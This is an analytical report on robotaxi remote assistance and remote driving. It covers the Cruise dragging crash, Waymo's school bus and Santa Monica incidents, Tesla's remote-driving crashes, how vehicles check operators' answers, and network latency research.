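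Missing information is a less plausible explanation for the two crashes in Austin. In July 2025 the operator took over because the ADS would not go forward, then accelerated and turned left towards the fence. In January 2026 the operator took over a stopped car and drove straight into the barricade. Construction barricades are meant to be noticed, and a fence behind a kerb is easy to see. Tesla's filing on the January crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), records clear weather and scrapes to the car's front-left fender and tyre. Misjudging the gap at that corner would cause damage like this, and flat video makes that mistake easier to make, but people also scrape their cars from the driver's seat. The filing gives no cause, so delay on the link or brief inattention could also explain the crash.

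The safety monitors who had asked for help in Austin were sitting in the cars, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, and could see the street directly. It is unclear from the narratives whether either monitor tried to stop the car or had time to.

Electrek's count covers filings on crashes through about mid-June 2026. Tesla keeps the number of remote drives secret, so the three crashes aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. They also can't show whether remote drivers do worse than people in the car would have done in the same difficult situations.

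### When the ADS labels the picture

The ADS can also influence how an operator interprets the scene, for example through the 3D drawing that Waymo's agents see next to the live video. The drawing will omit a cyclist the ADS has missed, and may show a traffic cone where the ADS has mistaken a person for one. An agent who trusts the drawing then repeats the car's mistake, so the agent's answer is not independent confirmation of the car's.

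Designers have good reasons to add such labels anyway. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) tested them on 37 people who acted as remote assistants for a vehicle at a busy city junction, in a laboratory study at the German Aerospace Center. The researchers compared the driver's view with one from above and behind the vehicle and one from directly overhead. They also varied whether there was fog and whether the display used the vehicle's sensor data to draw boxes around relevant road users.

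The choice of view affected how long people took to decide, among other things, but no view was best in every situation. The driver's view lets one object hide another and distorts distances. The overhead view avoids both problems but makes it harder to recognise what an object is. The boxes made up for poor visibility in fog, which confirmed an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, where the boxes reduced collisions when participants had to decide when a vehicle could safely turn left across traffic.

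The benefit depends on the boxes being right. In clear weather, an operator can compare a box with the video and notice that it surrounds nothing, or that a pedestrian has no box. In thick fog, when the boxes are most useful, the operator can't make that comparison. The operator may still decide better than the ADS whether to turn, but can't independently confirm what is on the road.

The layout of the screen can add to the problem. In interviews reported in *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), several people who had tried a remote operation interface said the live video took up most of their attention. Three of them thought an operator might miss a warning at the edge of the screen. The suggested remedy is to overlay more of the information on the video, where the operator is already looking. That should make correct warnings harder to miss, but it gives incorrect ones the same prominence.

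Psychologists call people's tendency to accept what a machine tells them automation bias. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), a study of people watching drone missions, describes it as a well-known problem and raises the question of how they perceive a situation when a drone gives them incorrect information. Robotaxi operators are very likely prone to it too, but evidence from drone missions can't establish how often they would follow a wrong label. The wrong answer about the Austin school bus is not an example of automation bias, because the question that NTSB investigators recorded correctly identified the bus and its signals.

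### A car that didn't wait

The Cruise accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how the faults can combine. That evening, a robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light while a pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

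Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) draws on both to build a single timeline. Times in the table are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.8 seconds before | The ADS predicts paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could meet, but does not consider that the two might collide |
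| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its ADS records a side impact |
| 1.78 seconds after | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 seconds after | It moves off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 seconds after | A mismatch between the wheels' speeds triggers a stop |
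| 8.8 seconds after | The robotaxi comes to rest |

The ADS misclassified the collision as a side impact. To work out which part of the car had been hit, its collision detection system checked where the ADS had been tracking objects just before the impact. By then the lidar could detect little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, and the system wrongly placed her at the side of the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but Cruise had programmed the car to respond to a side impact by moving to the outermost lane and stopping there. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the ADS determined that it still had to find a place to stop.

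The ADS had also stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian about 0.3 seconds before the impact. Exponent concluded that this did not cause the dragging, because Cruise's collision software treated any object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable person. It also found no sensor or computer failure, and no software fault, that could have contributed. A spare sensor of the same type in the same position would therefore probably have made no difference.

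All three faults in the table at the start of this section occurred. The car's body hid much of the pedestrian from the lidar, the ADS misinterpreted the collision, and the car moved off after one-twentieth of a second without waiting for anyone's advice.

Exponent found that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible in the wide-angle left camera from the impact until the car's final stop. The ADS briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but never classified or tracked them. A person looking at that camera's video might well have realised that somebody was trapped, but an operator relying on a drawing of the objects the ADS was tracking would not have seen her.

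The remote staff had no real chance to prevent the dragging. If they connected at the five-second mark, they had only 0.8 seconds before the car began its own stop. Even if they had connected the instant the car moved off, they would have had only four seconds. Drivers usually take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, according to Exponent's analysis, and that figure is for drivers already watching the road.

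Fortune (2024) reported that Quinn Emanuel's investigation could not establish what the remote staff saw. A Cruise employee interviewed members of the team about a week after the collision. According to the notes, one had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm these accounts because one of the two declined an interview and the other did not reply.

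The notes suggest that the remote staff saw an impact and a moving car, but not that anyone understood at the time that a person was underneath. This is weaker than Koopman's conclusion that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team labelled it minor, partly because of how the remote staff had described it, which would be strange if the staff had known about the person. At a meeting the next day, a federal regulator asked whether remote assistance could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and a Cruise manager said yes. But emergency crews had told the remote staff to keep the car still, so his answer may refer to what the staff knew after it had stopped.

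Two Cruise managers also gave different accounts of when the car moved, according to Luu's published notes on the investigation. One wrote in an internal message that the car drove forward during the first remote session, and the other wrote that it moved before the remote staff connected. The car sent a short recording of the collision when it called for help, so the first manager may have been describing recorded movement. In either case, the car moved without waiting for the remote staff to respond.

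That manager, Matt Wood, studied data from the remote assistance centre, and one of his clues was that the car's video moved up and down. At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, he told colleagues about the movement. Someone in the car would have felt it immediately. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

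None of this makes the dragging an operator's error. According to notes from a Cruise meeting on 3 October, the car pulled over because remote assistance had characterised the crash as a minor collision, which seems to blame the remote staff. If the timeline is correct, that can't be right, because the car moved off before a person could have characterised the crash. The remote staff's own failings came later. Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called about two minutes after the crash. Koopman also advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since Cruise commissioned them. That makes the reports' admissions about the ADS more credible.

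### A car that did wait

Waymo's collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 went differently after the impact. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queued near an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road, passing between it and the large SUV in front. An empty Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

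The queue had hidden the child, so an operator watching the car's cameras would not have seen her any earlier. Waymo says the car detected her and slowed to under 6 mph before the impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. But NHTSA (2026), in the document that opened its investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful person might have slowed down on seeing them, but nothing would have prompted the car to send a request unless its ADS also recognised the risk.

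The car stopped in its lane almost immediately after hitting her. It moved to the kerb only after the remote agent had called 911 and directed it there, and it stayed until the police arrived. In San Francisco, the car had moved before the remote staff understood what had happened. Koopman's main recommendation from the Cruise case is that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks traffic, and should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be underneath it.

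The Santa Monica car behaved in line with that advice, but it isn't clear that Waymo's cars always do. The company told Senator Markey that its vehicles pull over after detecting a crash, whether or not an agent has confirmed the crash. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the Santa Monica car stayed in its lane until an agent directed it to the kerb. If Waymo's cars normally pull over by themselves, a person trapped underneath depends on the ADS assessing the collision correctly, and the remote operator could again connect too late to help.

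## Does the vehicle catch a wrong answer from its operator?

Waiting for a remote operator makes a vehicle safer only if the operator's answer is right or the vehicle rejects a wrong one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven companies' responses included assurances that their vehicles reject bad advice, but the two it quotes are not equally strong. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act" on unsafe guidance. Waymo wrote that its automated driving system "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". Waymo claimed only an ability to reject suggestions, so its statement would still be true if a Waymo car sometimes followed a wrong one.

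### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

When the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, the bus was stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic and no divider. The car was in the left eastbound through-lane, with two lanes between it and the bus. The stop arms were extended on the side of the bus facing the car. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

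NTSB investigators used video to work out what happened:

1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the left westbound lane, between the bus and the Waymo car.
3. The Waymo car asked its remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
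6. The Waymo car drove past with the stop arms still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same.

The NTSB's wording is not entirely clear about whether all three vehicles in step 2 had passed before the car sent its question. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, says the car sent it after several cars had passed.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and the account it released on 3 March 2026 is preliminary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028, and warned against guessing the root cause before then. The public facts are not enough to identify the cause, but they make some explanations less likely than others.

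### Why the agent might have answered "No"

A slow connection is unlikely to have given the agent an outdated picture, a possibility that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raises. The car was standing still and the stop arms stayed out, so a picture several seconds old would have shown much the same scene as a live one. The agent also worked in Michigan, where the connection is faster than at Waymo's overseas centres. A video feed that froze before the arms came out could still explain the answer, but the NTSB has not reported one.

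A poor view is more plausible. The sun had risen about half an hour earlier and was low in the south-east while the car faced east, so the forward cameras may have picked up glare. Each of the three vehicles in the left westbound lane could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Flashing lights are also easy to miss on choppy video, though the stop arms are not. If the picture was bad, it may have caused both the car's uncertainty and the agent's mistake. The NTSB has not published what the agent's screen showed.

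The other drivers may have misled the agent too. Someone who sees three or four cars pass a bus without slowing may assume that it isn't loading. If the ADS treats other vehicles' behaviour as evidence about the bus, the same traffic could have made it less sure that it should stay where it was. The car and the agent would then have relied on the same misleading evidence, even if the agent had a perfect picture.

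The senator's office also asks whether the agent held an American driving licence. An agent in Michigan probably did. The agent was asked about what they could see, and answering took no knowledge of Texas law. Training could still have mattered if the agent instead answered whether the car had to stop. Many states let oncoming traffic continue past a school bus when a median divides the road. An agent who wrongly thought this rule applied to a wide street like East Oltorf might have replied "No".

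The agent may also have pressed the wrong button. Investigators could probably distinguish between most of these possibilities by checking Waymo's logs and interviewing the agent. Waymo is a party to the NTSB investigation.

### How the question was worded

A "No" to Waymo's question could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals aren't active. The phrase "active signals" doesn't mention the stop arms, so an agent might check only the lights.

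Still, the wording is unlikely to explain the mistake by itself. The question named the right hazard, and people who are unsure tend to agree with what a question suggests, which should have made the agent more likely to answer "Yes". But if Waymo's cars often send this question about parked buses with their lights off, "No" will usually be the right answer, and agents may start giving it out of habit without looking carefully. Waymo has not published how often its agents see the question or how they usually answer.

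The wording also determined the effect of a mistake, because answering "No" allowed the car to proceed. The first question in this table is Waymo's, and the other two are invented for comparison.

| Question | Answer that keeps the car waiting | Effect of a careless "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a school bus with active signals? | Yes | The car passes the bus |
| Has the bus turned off its lights and folded its stop arms? | No | The car waits longer than it needs to |
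| Are the stop arms out, folded or not visible? | Out, or not visible | None, because the agent must choose what is on the screen |

The second wording protects only against a habit of answering "No", because an agent in the habit of answering "Yes" would send the car past the bus. The third protects against both habits and lets the agent say that the picture is unclear. It is unknown whether the agent in Novi had any such option.

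### Why the car accepted the answer

Data from the car's sensors can contradict an agent's advice about a physical obstacle such as a cyclist. The ADS can also, in principle, detect outdated advice by comparing the current scene with the one it sent. But when it queries the agent about what something is or means, its own evidence is usually inconclusive, so it has little to check the answer against.

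Suppose agents answer the school bus question correctly 99% of the time, whether or not the signals are active. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a "No" divides the odds that the signals are active by 99.

| ADS's estimate that the signals are active, before the answer | Estimate after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

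Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer, so these numbers are only an example. If the ADS is 50% confident that the car should stay where it is, it has good reason to accept the agent's answer. At 99.9%, it should keep the car where it is. The check works best at that level of confidence, but the ADS would then have had little reason to request help.

The car still doesn't have to follow the operator's answer. A 1% chance that the signals are active may be too high, because waiting another ten seconds does almost no harm and driving past a loading school bus could kill a child. The ADS could require a second answer before passing anything that looked like a school bus, or wait until its own sensors showed that the arms had folded. Either rule would leave more cars standing in the road beside buses that had finished loading or were only parked.

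The car could also have reversed the decision to proceed as it got closer to the stop arms and its view of them probably improved. Yet it continued past the bus. Perhaps the ADS still could not classify the scene with confidence, or perhaps it treated the agent's answer as final. The second would be a design fault, and probably easier to fix.

In January 2024, a mistaken command sent a Waymo car into an intersection on a red light. Like the Austin case, this error was about the meaning of a signal, as the argument above would predict, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern. They are also a skewed sample, because nobody outside the company hears about it when a car rejects a wrong answer. Koopman points out that most of the school bus reports come from Austin because the district's buses carry enforcement cameras. A wrong answer about a bus without cameras might never become public,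 so outsiders can't estimate what share of wrong answers Waymo's cars catch.

### What collision avoidance still covers

Waymo has argued, however, that a car acting on wrong information about a school bus still avoids people. It made this argument in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed in December when it recalled 3,067 vehicles over an earlier school bus defect. Waymo accepted that driving past a stopped school bus may carry a higher risk of collision than waiting, but added that the sensors for detecting and avoiding vulnerable people "remained fully functional" and that no collisions had occurred. The defect was in the software and the filing does not mention remote agents, but the same reasoning applies when an agent makes the mistake.

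The reply is sound when the car can already see the child. If a child had been crossing in front of the Waymo car in Austin, the agent's "No" would probably not have made the car drive on. The agent was answering the ADS's question about the bus and had not told it to ignore pedestrians.

The vehicle is much less able to catch an operator's mistake when it can't yet see a child. A school bus blocks the view, so a child walking around the front of it may step into the next lane with almost no warning. Drivers must stop for the bus whether or not they see a child, which protects children nobody has detected. A car that relies on its sensors instead of stopping loses that protection.

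A car that starts to brake a quarter of a second after a child appears, and slows by 7 metres per second every second (hard braking on a dry road), needs only about 6 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 21 metres from 35 mph, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street. The Waymo car set off from a standstill, so it was probably going slower than the limit, but the NTSB has not published its speed.

The Santa Monica collision shows this limit. NTSB investigators recorded that the car braked from 17 mph but still hit the girl. No agent had given the car a wrong answer, so the case is evidence only about how well collision avoidance works when something hides a child.

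In a letter to Waymo about an earlier incident, NHTSA described one of the company's cars coming out of a side street, crossing in front of a stopped school bus near students who were getting off, and then passing the stop arm on the other side. Nobody has suggested that a remote agent caused this, but it shows how close children can be when a car gets the signals wrong.

Collision avoidance does even less to limit the car's effect on other drivers. In Austin, the vehicle behind the Waymo car also passed the bus, and the Waymo car's sensors could not have protected a child from that vehicle. Its driver might have gone anyway, since four others already had, but the Waymo car blocked the lane while it was stopped and opened it by leaving.

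### One wrong answer or many?

The December 2025 recall makes it harder to tell how much of Waymo's school bus problem comes from its agents. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do, some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the ADS determined that they were in its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour. It finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

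To a bystander, the January incident would have looked like the old defect, since in both cases the car stopped for the bus and then left too early. But in January the car had first sent a question to a human agent. The update may have made cars less likely to move without human input, so that they sent more questions to agents. If so, staff would now be making some of the errors that the software used to make. This is a guess, and Waymo has not said whether the number of such questions rose.

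In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator said most of the incidents it had identified came after the software update, and that it will look for their causes. The number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), although the Austin school district alone documented 19 violations. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

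The remedy depends on how many of the later incidents involved an agent's answer, which is unknown. If agents wrongly cleared most of those cars to go, Waymo needs better questions, better training or a stricter check on what its agents tell the cars. If most of the cars left without asking, the agents are a small part of the problem, and the agent's part in the East Oltorf Street incident was unusual. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route, but has not said whether an agent played a part.

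Waymo could have reduced the risk without knowing the answer. Koopman notes that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and that Waymo refused. He adds that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used bus positions from online tracking apps to keep its cars away from the buses.

Remote assistance also appears in a recall that Waymo filed in July 2026, this time as part of the remedy. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six incidents in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said that the ADS had failed to recognise the zones, had put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, or both. It did not attribute any of the incidents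 to its remote staff.

Most of the remedy was new software, but Waymo also made operational changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car has entered a freeway construction zone. Agents should be useful there, because a person can usually tell from a row of cones which lanes are open. But a car that has just misread the cones may not be able to check an agent's advice about them reliably. It could reject a good route out of the zone or accept one that leads further in, though it should still refuse to drive into a parked truck. Waymo did not explain in the filing what agents can now do in a construction zone or how the car checks their suggestions.

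## How much delay can remote advice and remote driving tolerate?

An operator can read a scene correctly and still give bad advice, because the street may change before the answer reaches the car. How much delay is tolerable depends on the task. When a stationary car needs someone to identify a plastic bag, a picture that is two seconds old does no harm, but a delay of a few tenths of a second makes remote steering harder.

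### Where the time goes

Video capture, compression, transmission, display, the operator's reaction, the return transmission to the car and the car's response all add delay. At 30 frames a second, capture alone can take up to 33 milliseconds (ms), the gap between frames.

One-way latency is the time a picture or command takes to travel in one direction over the link. Glass-to-glass latency is the total time from capture through the camera lens to display on the operator's screen, which is how old the picture is when the operator sees it.

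The mobile network may account for only a small part of the delay in the video a remote driver sees. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) flashed a light in front of a camera in a laboratory and timed how long it took to appear on a screen. Without a mobile network in between, most results were between 150 and 160 ms. They estimate that the 5G network in Modena, Italy, typically adds only 18 to 20 ms. The total exceeds the usual target for remote driving, which they give as 100 to 150 ms, but they still consider it workable.

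*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern with a real car on a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. The video delay averaged 202 ms and sometimes exceeded 300 ms, while a command and the car's reply together took 47 ms. The video delays are accurate to about 50 ms because the researchers read them from a film of two clocks. The car's steering usually followed the operator's wheel closely, but the combined lag of the network and the steering system sometimes reached 750 ms.

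### Why the average can mislead

An operator can get used to a steady delay of 100 ms, but sudden long delays are harder to handle, and they are common on ordinary mobile networks. For *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues spent about six months driving loops around central Minneapolis while streaming a research car's sensor recordings over 5G. When they streamed the raw feed from one front camera, the typical frame took 73.5 ms to cross the network, but 8.7% of frames took more than half a second.

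When the network slowed down, new video frames also queued behind old ones, so the picture fell further behind. In one drive with three cameras, the delay rose from 0.1 seconds to 4 seconds, and such episodes could last more than 30 seconds. Some of the worst came when the phone serving as the car's modem switched between base stations several times in quick succession.

If a frame is late, the display may repeat the previous one. An operator will quickly notice the freeze if the car is moving. But if the car is stopped at a quiet junction, a frozen picture looks almost the same as a live one, and the operator may not realise that a cyclist has since arrived. A queue of frames can be even harder to spot, because the video may play smoothly but several seconds late.

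These delays tend to occur in particular places. In Minneapolis, the phone sometimes switched back and forth between base stations as the car turned. In Modena, the share of 5G data packets that arrived fell from nearly 100% to about 90% in some densely built streets and complex intersections. A robotaxi is likely to need help in the same places, so the operator's picture can degrade just when the ADS is having trouble with a difficult junction.

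Robotaxi companies may see shorter delays than Fezeu and colleagues did, who used ordinary smartphones as modems. The researchers suggest that a car connected to several mobile networks at once could avoid some of the worst delays.

### Trading sharpness for speed

Compression makes each frame smaller, so it arrives sooner. In Minneapolis, 29% of the frames in the raw feed took more than 100 ms from capture to decoding. With H.265, a common video compression standard, only about 0.5% did, or about nine frames a minute. Nobody will notice these late frames if they are spread out, but nine in a row would stall the picture for about a third of a second.

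An operator who has to turn or change lanes also needs the side views. With three cameras, 13% of frames were late on one streaming system and 4% on another that adapts to network conditions. Lidar was far worse, with one sensor producing 277 megabits per second while the network that Fezeu and colleagues mainly used could upload about 78 on average. Even after they thinned the data heavily, a typical lidar sweep took two seconds to arrive. This may be one reason Waymo shows its agents a 3D drawing, which needs much less data.

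*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people took longer to react when the video was heavily compressed. Slower reactions can therefore cancel out the transmission time a company saves by compressing its video.

Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios*, tried to avoid this by removing detail only from the less important parts of the picture. One version kept the lane ahead sharp, and another also used object-detection software to choose what to keep. Participants judged the result good enough for remote driving. But if the software overlooks a pedestrian, the second version may blur the pedestrian, and the operator would then lose detail where the software had made a mistake.

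The best balance between image sharpness and delay depends on the task. A stationary car can take an extra second to send a sharp picture of a traffic light, but a remote driver may be better off with a less sharp picture that is more recent.

### What the companies reported

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these one-way figures from the companies' letters and from follow-up correspondence:

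| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | No figure |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | No figure |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Zoox | No figure | 333 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No figure |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | No figure |
| Tesla | No figure | No figure |
| Aurora (trucks) | No figure | No figure |

The table is a poor basis for ranking the companies because they may not have measured the same thing. Markey asked how long it takes a person to start handling a vehicle's request, and then how long the vehicle takes to act on that person's input. The companies mostly gave one-way latency instead, which leaves out any wait for a free operator, and that wait could be far longer than the transmission time.

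The companies' latency figures may not be directly comparable. Waymo's letter defines latency as the time needed to transmit a piece of information, and gives a median. May Mobility gives a typical figure for transmission from the vehicle to the company's centre. Nuro wrote of a "total delay" of a few hundred milliseconds, which may include processing the video. If one company starts timing when the camera captures a frame and another when the modem sends it, their figures could differ by 100 ms or more on identical equipment.

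Motional's two figures differ because the video sent from the vehicle contains much more data than the instruction sent back. The same pattern appeared in Minneapolis, where the median control command took 17 ms.

The worst-case figures from May Mobility and Zoox are also hard to interpret, because half a second is short compared with the four-second delays in Minneapolis. The companies may have much better connections, or they may have left out periods when the link was barely working.

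### How far the car travels in the meantime

Motional's figures can illustrate how delay would affect remote driving, although its own agents cannot brake or steer a vehicle. If a hazard appears in front of a moving car and only the remote driver can respond, the picture takes 0.30 seconds to arrive and the brake command takes 0.08 seconds to return. The link therefore adds 0.38 seconds, during which the car travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by that time.

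| Speed | Link delay only (0.38 s) | With a one-second reaction (1.38 s) | With braking as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 1.2 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph | 1.7 m | 6.2 m | 7.6 m |
| 35 mph | 5.9 m | 21.6 m | 39.1 m |

The last column assumes hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared. The one-second reaction time is also an assumption, and it is optimistic for somebody watching a flat picture of an unfamiliar street.

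At 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder, the delay in the link adds about 0.3 metres to the distance the car travels before it responds to the remote operator. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, it adds 1.7 metres, which is enough to hit something that a driver in the seat would have avoided. At 35 mph it adds about 6 metres, more than a car's length.

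These distances are for a link that is working normally. If the picture were four seconds old, a car at 10 mph would travel 18 metres before the operator saw the hazard. Tesla's software checks the connection before remote driving begins, but the company didn't tell the senator what the car does if the connection gets worse during a manoeuvre. The reports on Tesla's three crashes under remote control don't include the latency.

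### Where the 300-millisecond limit comes from

Senator Markey's letters and his office's later findings both cite a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, which Neumeier reprinted in his thesis. Markey wrote in the letters that a 300 ms delay can reduce driving performance, and his office later wrote that it can make remote driving dangerous. The wording in the letters is closer to what the researchers measured.

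Twenty-eight people parked, steered around pylons, followed a winding course and drove a longer route in a simulator. The researchers tested no added delay, delays of 150 ms and 300 ms, and a delay that varied during the drive. They recorded how well people drove and asked them to rate their workload.

A 150 ms delay made no significant difference to driving. At 300 ms, participants drove clearly worse, especially around pylons, but they often coped with the same delay in simpler or slower tasks. They also lost confidence in remote driving as the study went on.

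This is good evidence that delay can impair remote driving, but it does not establish a safe limit, because performance could have started to decline anywhere between 150 and 300 ms. The evidence also does not cover remote advice, in which an ADS does the driving.

The companies' one-way figures are also hard to compare with the simulator's 300 ms. A remote driver notices the delay between turning the wheel and seeing the car turn, which includes both directions of the link, so a link with 150 ms each way adds 300 ms. If the simulator's delay covered the whole loop, a one-way figure of 150 ms would already match the level that caused trouble.

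The varying delay did not consistently make people drive worse. This conflicts with older research that Cauchi and colleagues cite, which found that remote drivers tolerate small, steady delays better than highly variable ones. The size of the variation may explain the disagreement, since a simulator study is unlikely to have included delays that grew to four seconds.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested delay and poor video together. Their 25 participants drove a simulated route with a rolling obstacle, roadworks, a broken traffic light, pedestrians getting off a bus and other problems. The system already had a delay of about 413 ms. The researchers added 100 or 300 ms and sent the video at 2,000 or 500 kilobits per second. For comparison, everyone also drove with no added delay and video at 9,000 kilobits per second.

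With 300 ms of extra delay and the better of the two reduced video settings, operators drove within 2 km/h of their speed in the best case, but with the poorer video they did not. Delay and poor video both increased the strain on operators and affected their driving modestly.

That looks reassuring beside the 2019 result, but even the shortest delay in the newer experiment was longer than the 300 ms that Neumeier's team had added. The experiment suggests that increasing the delay from about 0.4 to 0.7 seconds changes people's speed very little if the picture is decent. It can't show how much better they would have driven with almost no delay. Driving just as fast with a more delayed picture may not be a good sign either.

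Remote drivers naturally slow down to compensate for delay. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot drove more slowly as the delay grew, but their accuracy still fell. Delay makes steering unstable because the driver turns the wheel, sees no effect and turns it further. By the time the screen shows the first movement, the car has already begun the second, and the driver has to correct the excess with another late command. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports a test of software that used delayed camera pictures to keep a simulated car in its lane. The software's performance fell faster than the delay grew, so human impatience is not the only reason delay makes steering worse.

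Neumeier developed an algorithm that recommends a lower speed when the network is slow. Testouri and colleagues judged their own system safe below 20 km/h (about 12 mph), slightly above Tesla's limit. They based that judgement on the delays they measured, not on a test of how often drivers hit things.

### When old information is harmless

Remote advice can tolerate much more delay than remote driving. A Waymo agent in the United States takes seconds to answer, and the link accounts for only about 0.3 seconds of that time.

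When a stationary car sends a yes-or-no question, an old picture is harmless as long as the answer stays the same. Five seconds later, a bag will still be a bag and a row of cones will probably be in the same place, but a traffic light may have changed. A yellow light usually lasts three to six seconds, so an agent can correctly report yellow and the car can receive the answer after the light has turned red. Cummings gives this kind of explanation for a Waymo car entering a junction on red in January 2024. A school bus driver could also switch on the flashing lights just after an agent correctly answered that they were off.

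A remote agent who watches the live video until the moment of answering can still catch most changes in the scene, but one who has been studying a recording may give an answer that is out of date by the length of the whole exchange.

Advice can also arrive too late because the car has kept moving. At 25 mph a car covers about 45 metres in four seconds, and may have passed the gap that the agent wanted it to use. A path around a parked lorry can still work if the software fixes the path to the map, but another car may have moved into the way. The ADS can usually detect that car and reject the path. Motional avoids much of the problem by having the car slow or stop first.

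According to May Mobility's letter, its system blocks expired commands. This is a sensible protection against answers delayed in transmission. But it would not stop a prompt answer to an old image unless the time limit starts when the camera captures the scene, and May Mobility did not say when it starts.

In remote driving, the operator cannot wait for the scene to settle, because each command changes what the video should show next. The operator also has to respond to other people's movements through the same delay. Remote driving therefore tolerates very little delay at a junction full of pedestrians, but more when the car is moving slowly on an empty street.

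The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous level of delay for remote assistance, and it wants latency standards in his planned bill. There is probably no single threshold, because the tolerable delay depends on how quickly the situation can change. One limit for all remote work would be either needlessly strict for advising a stationary car about traffic cones or too loose for steering a car through traffic.

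### Does it matter that some operators are overseas?

The senator's office argues that greater distance increases the risk of lags and disruptions, and cites the gap between Waymo's American and Philippine centres. Waymo replies that distance matters much less than the route through the network. It says its American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart.

Waymo's comparison is weak. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so an extra 1,000 miles adds only 8 ms, too little to notice in a figure rounded to 150 ms. The Philippines are about 11,000 kilometres from California, which adds at least 55 ms. Distance therefore explains roughly half of the 100 ms gap, and indirect cable routes and network equipment may explain the rest.

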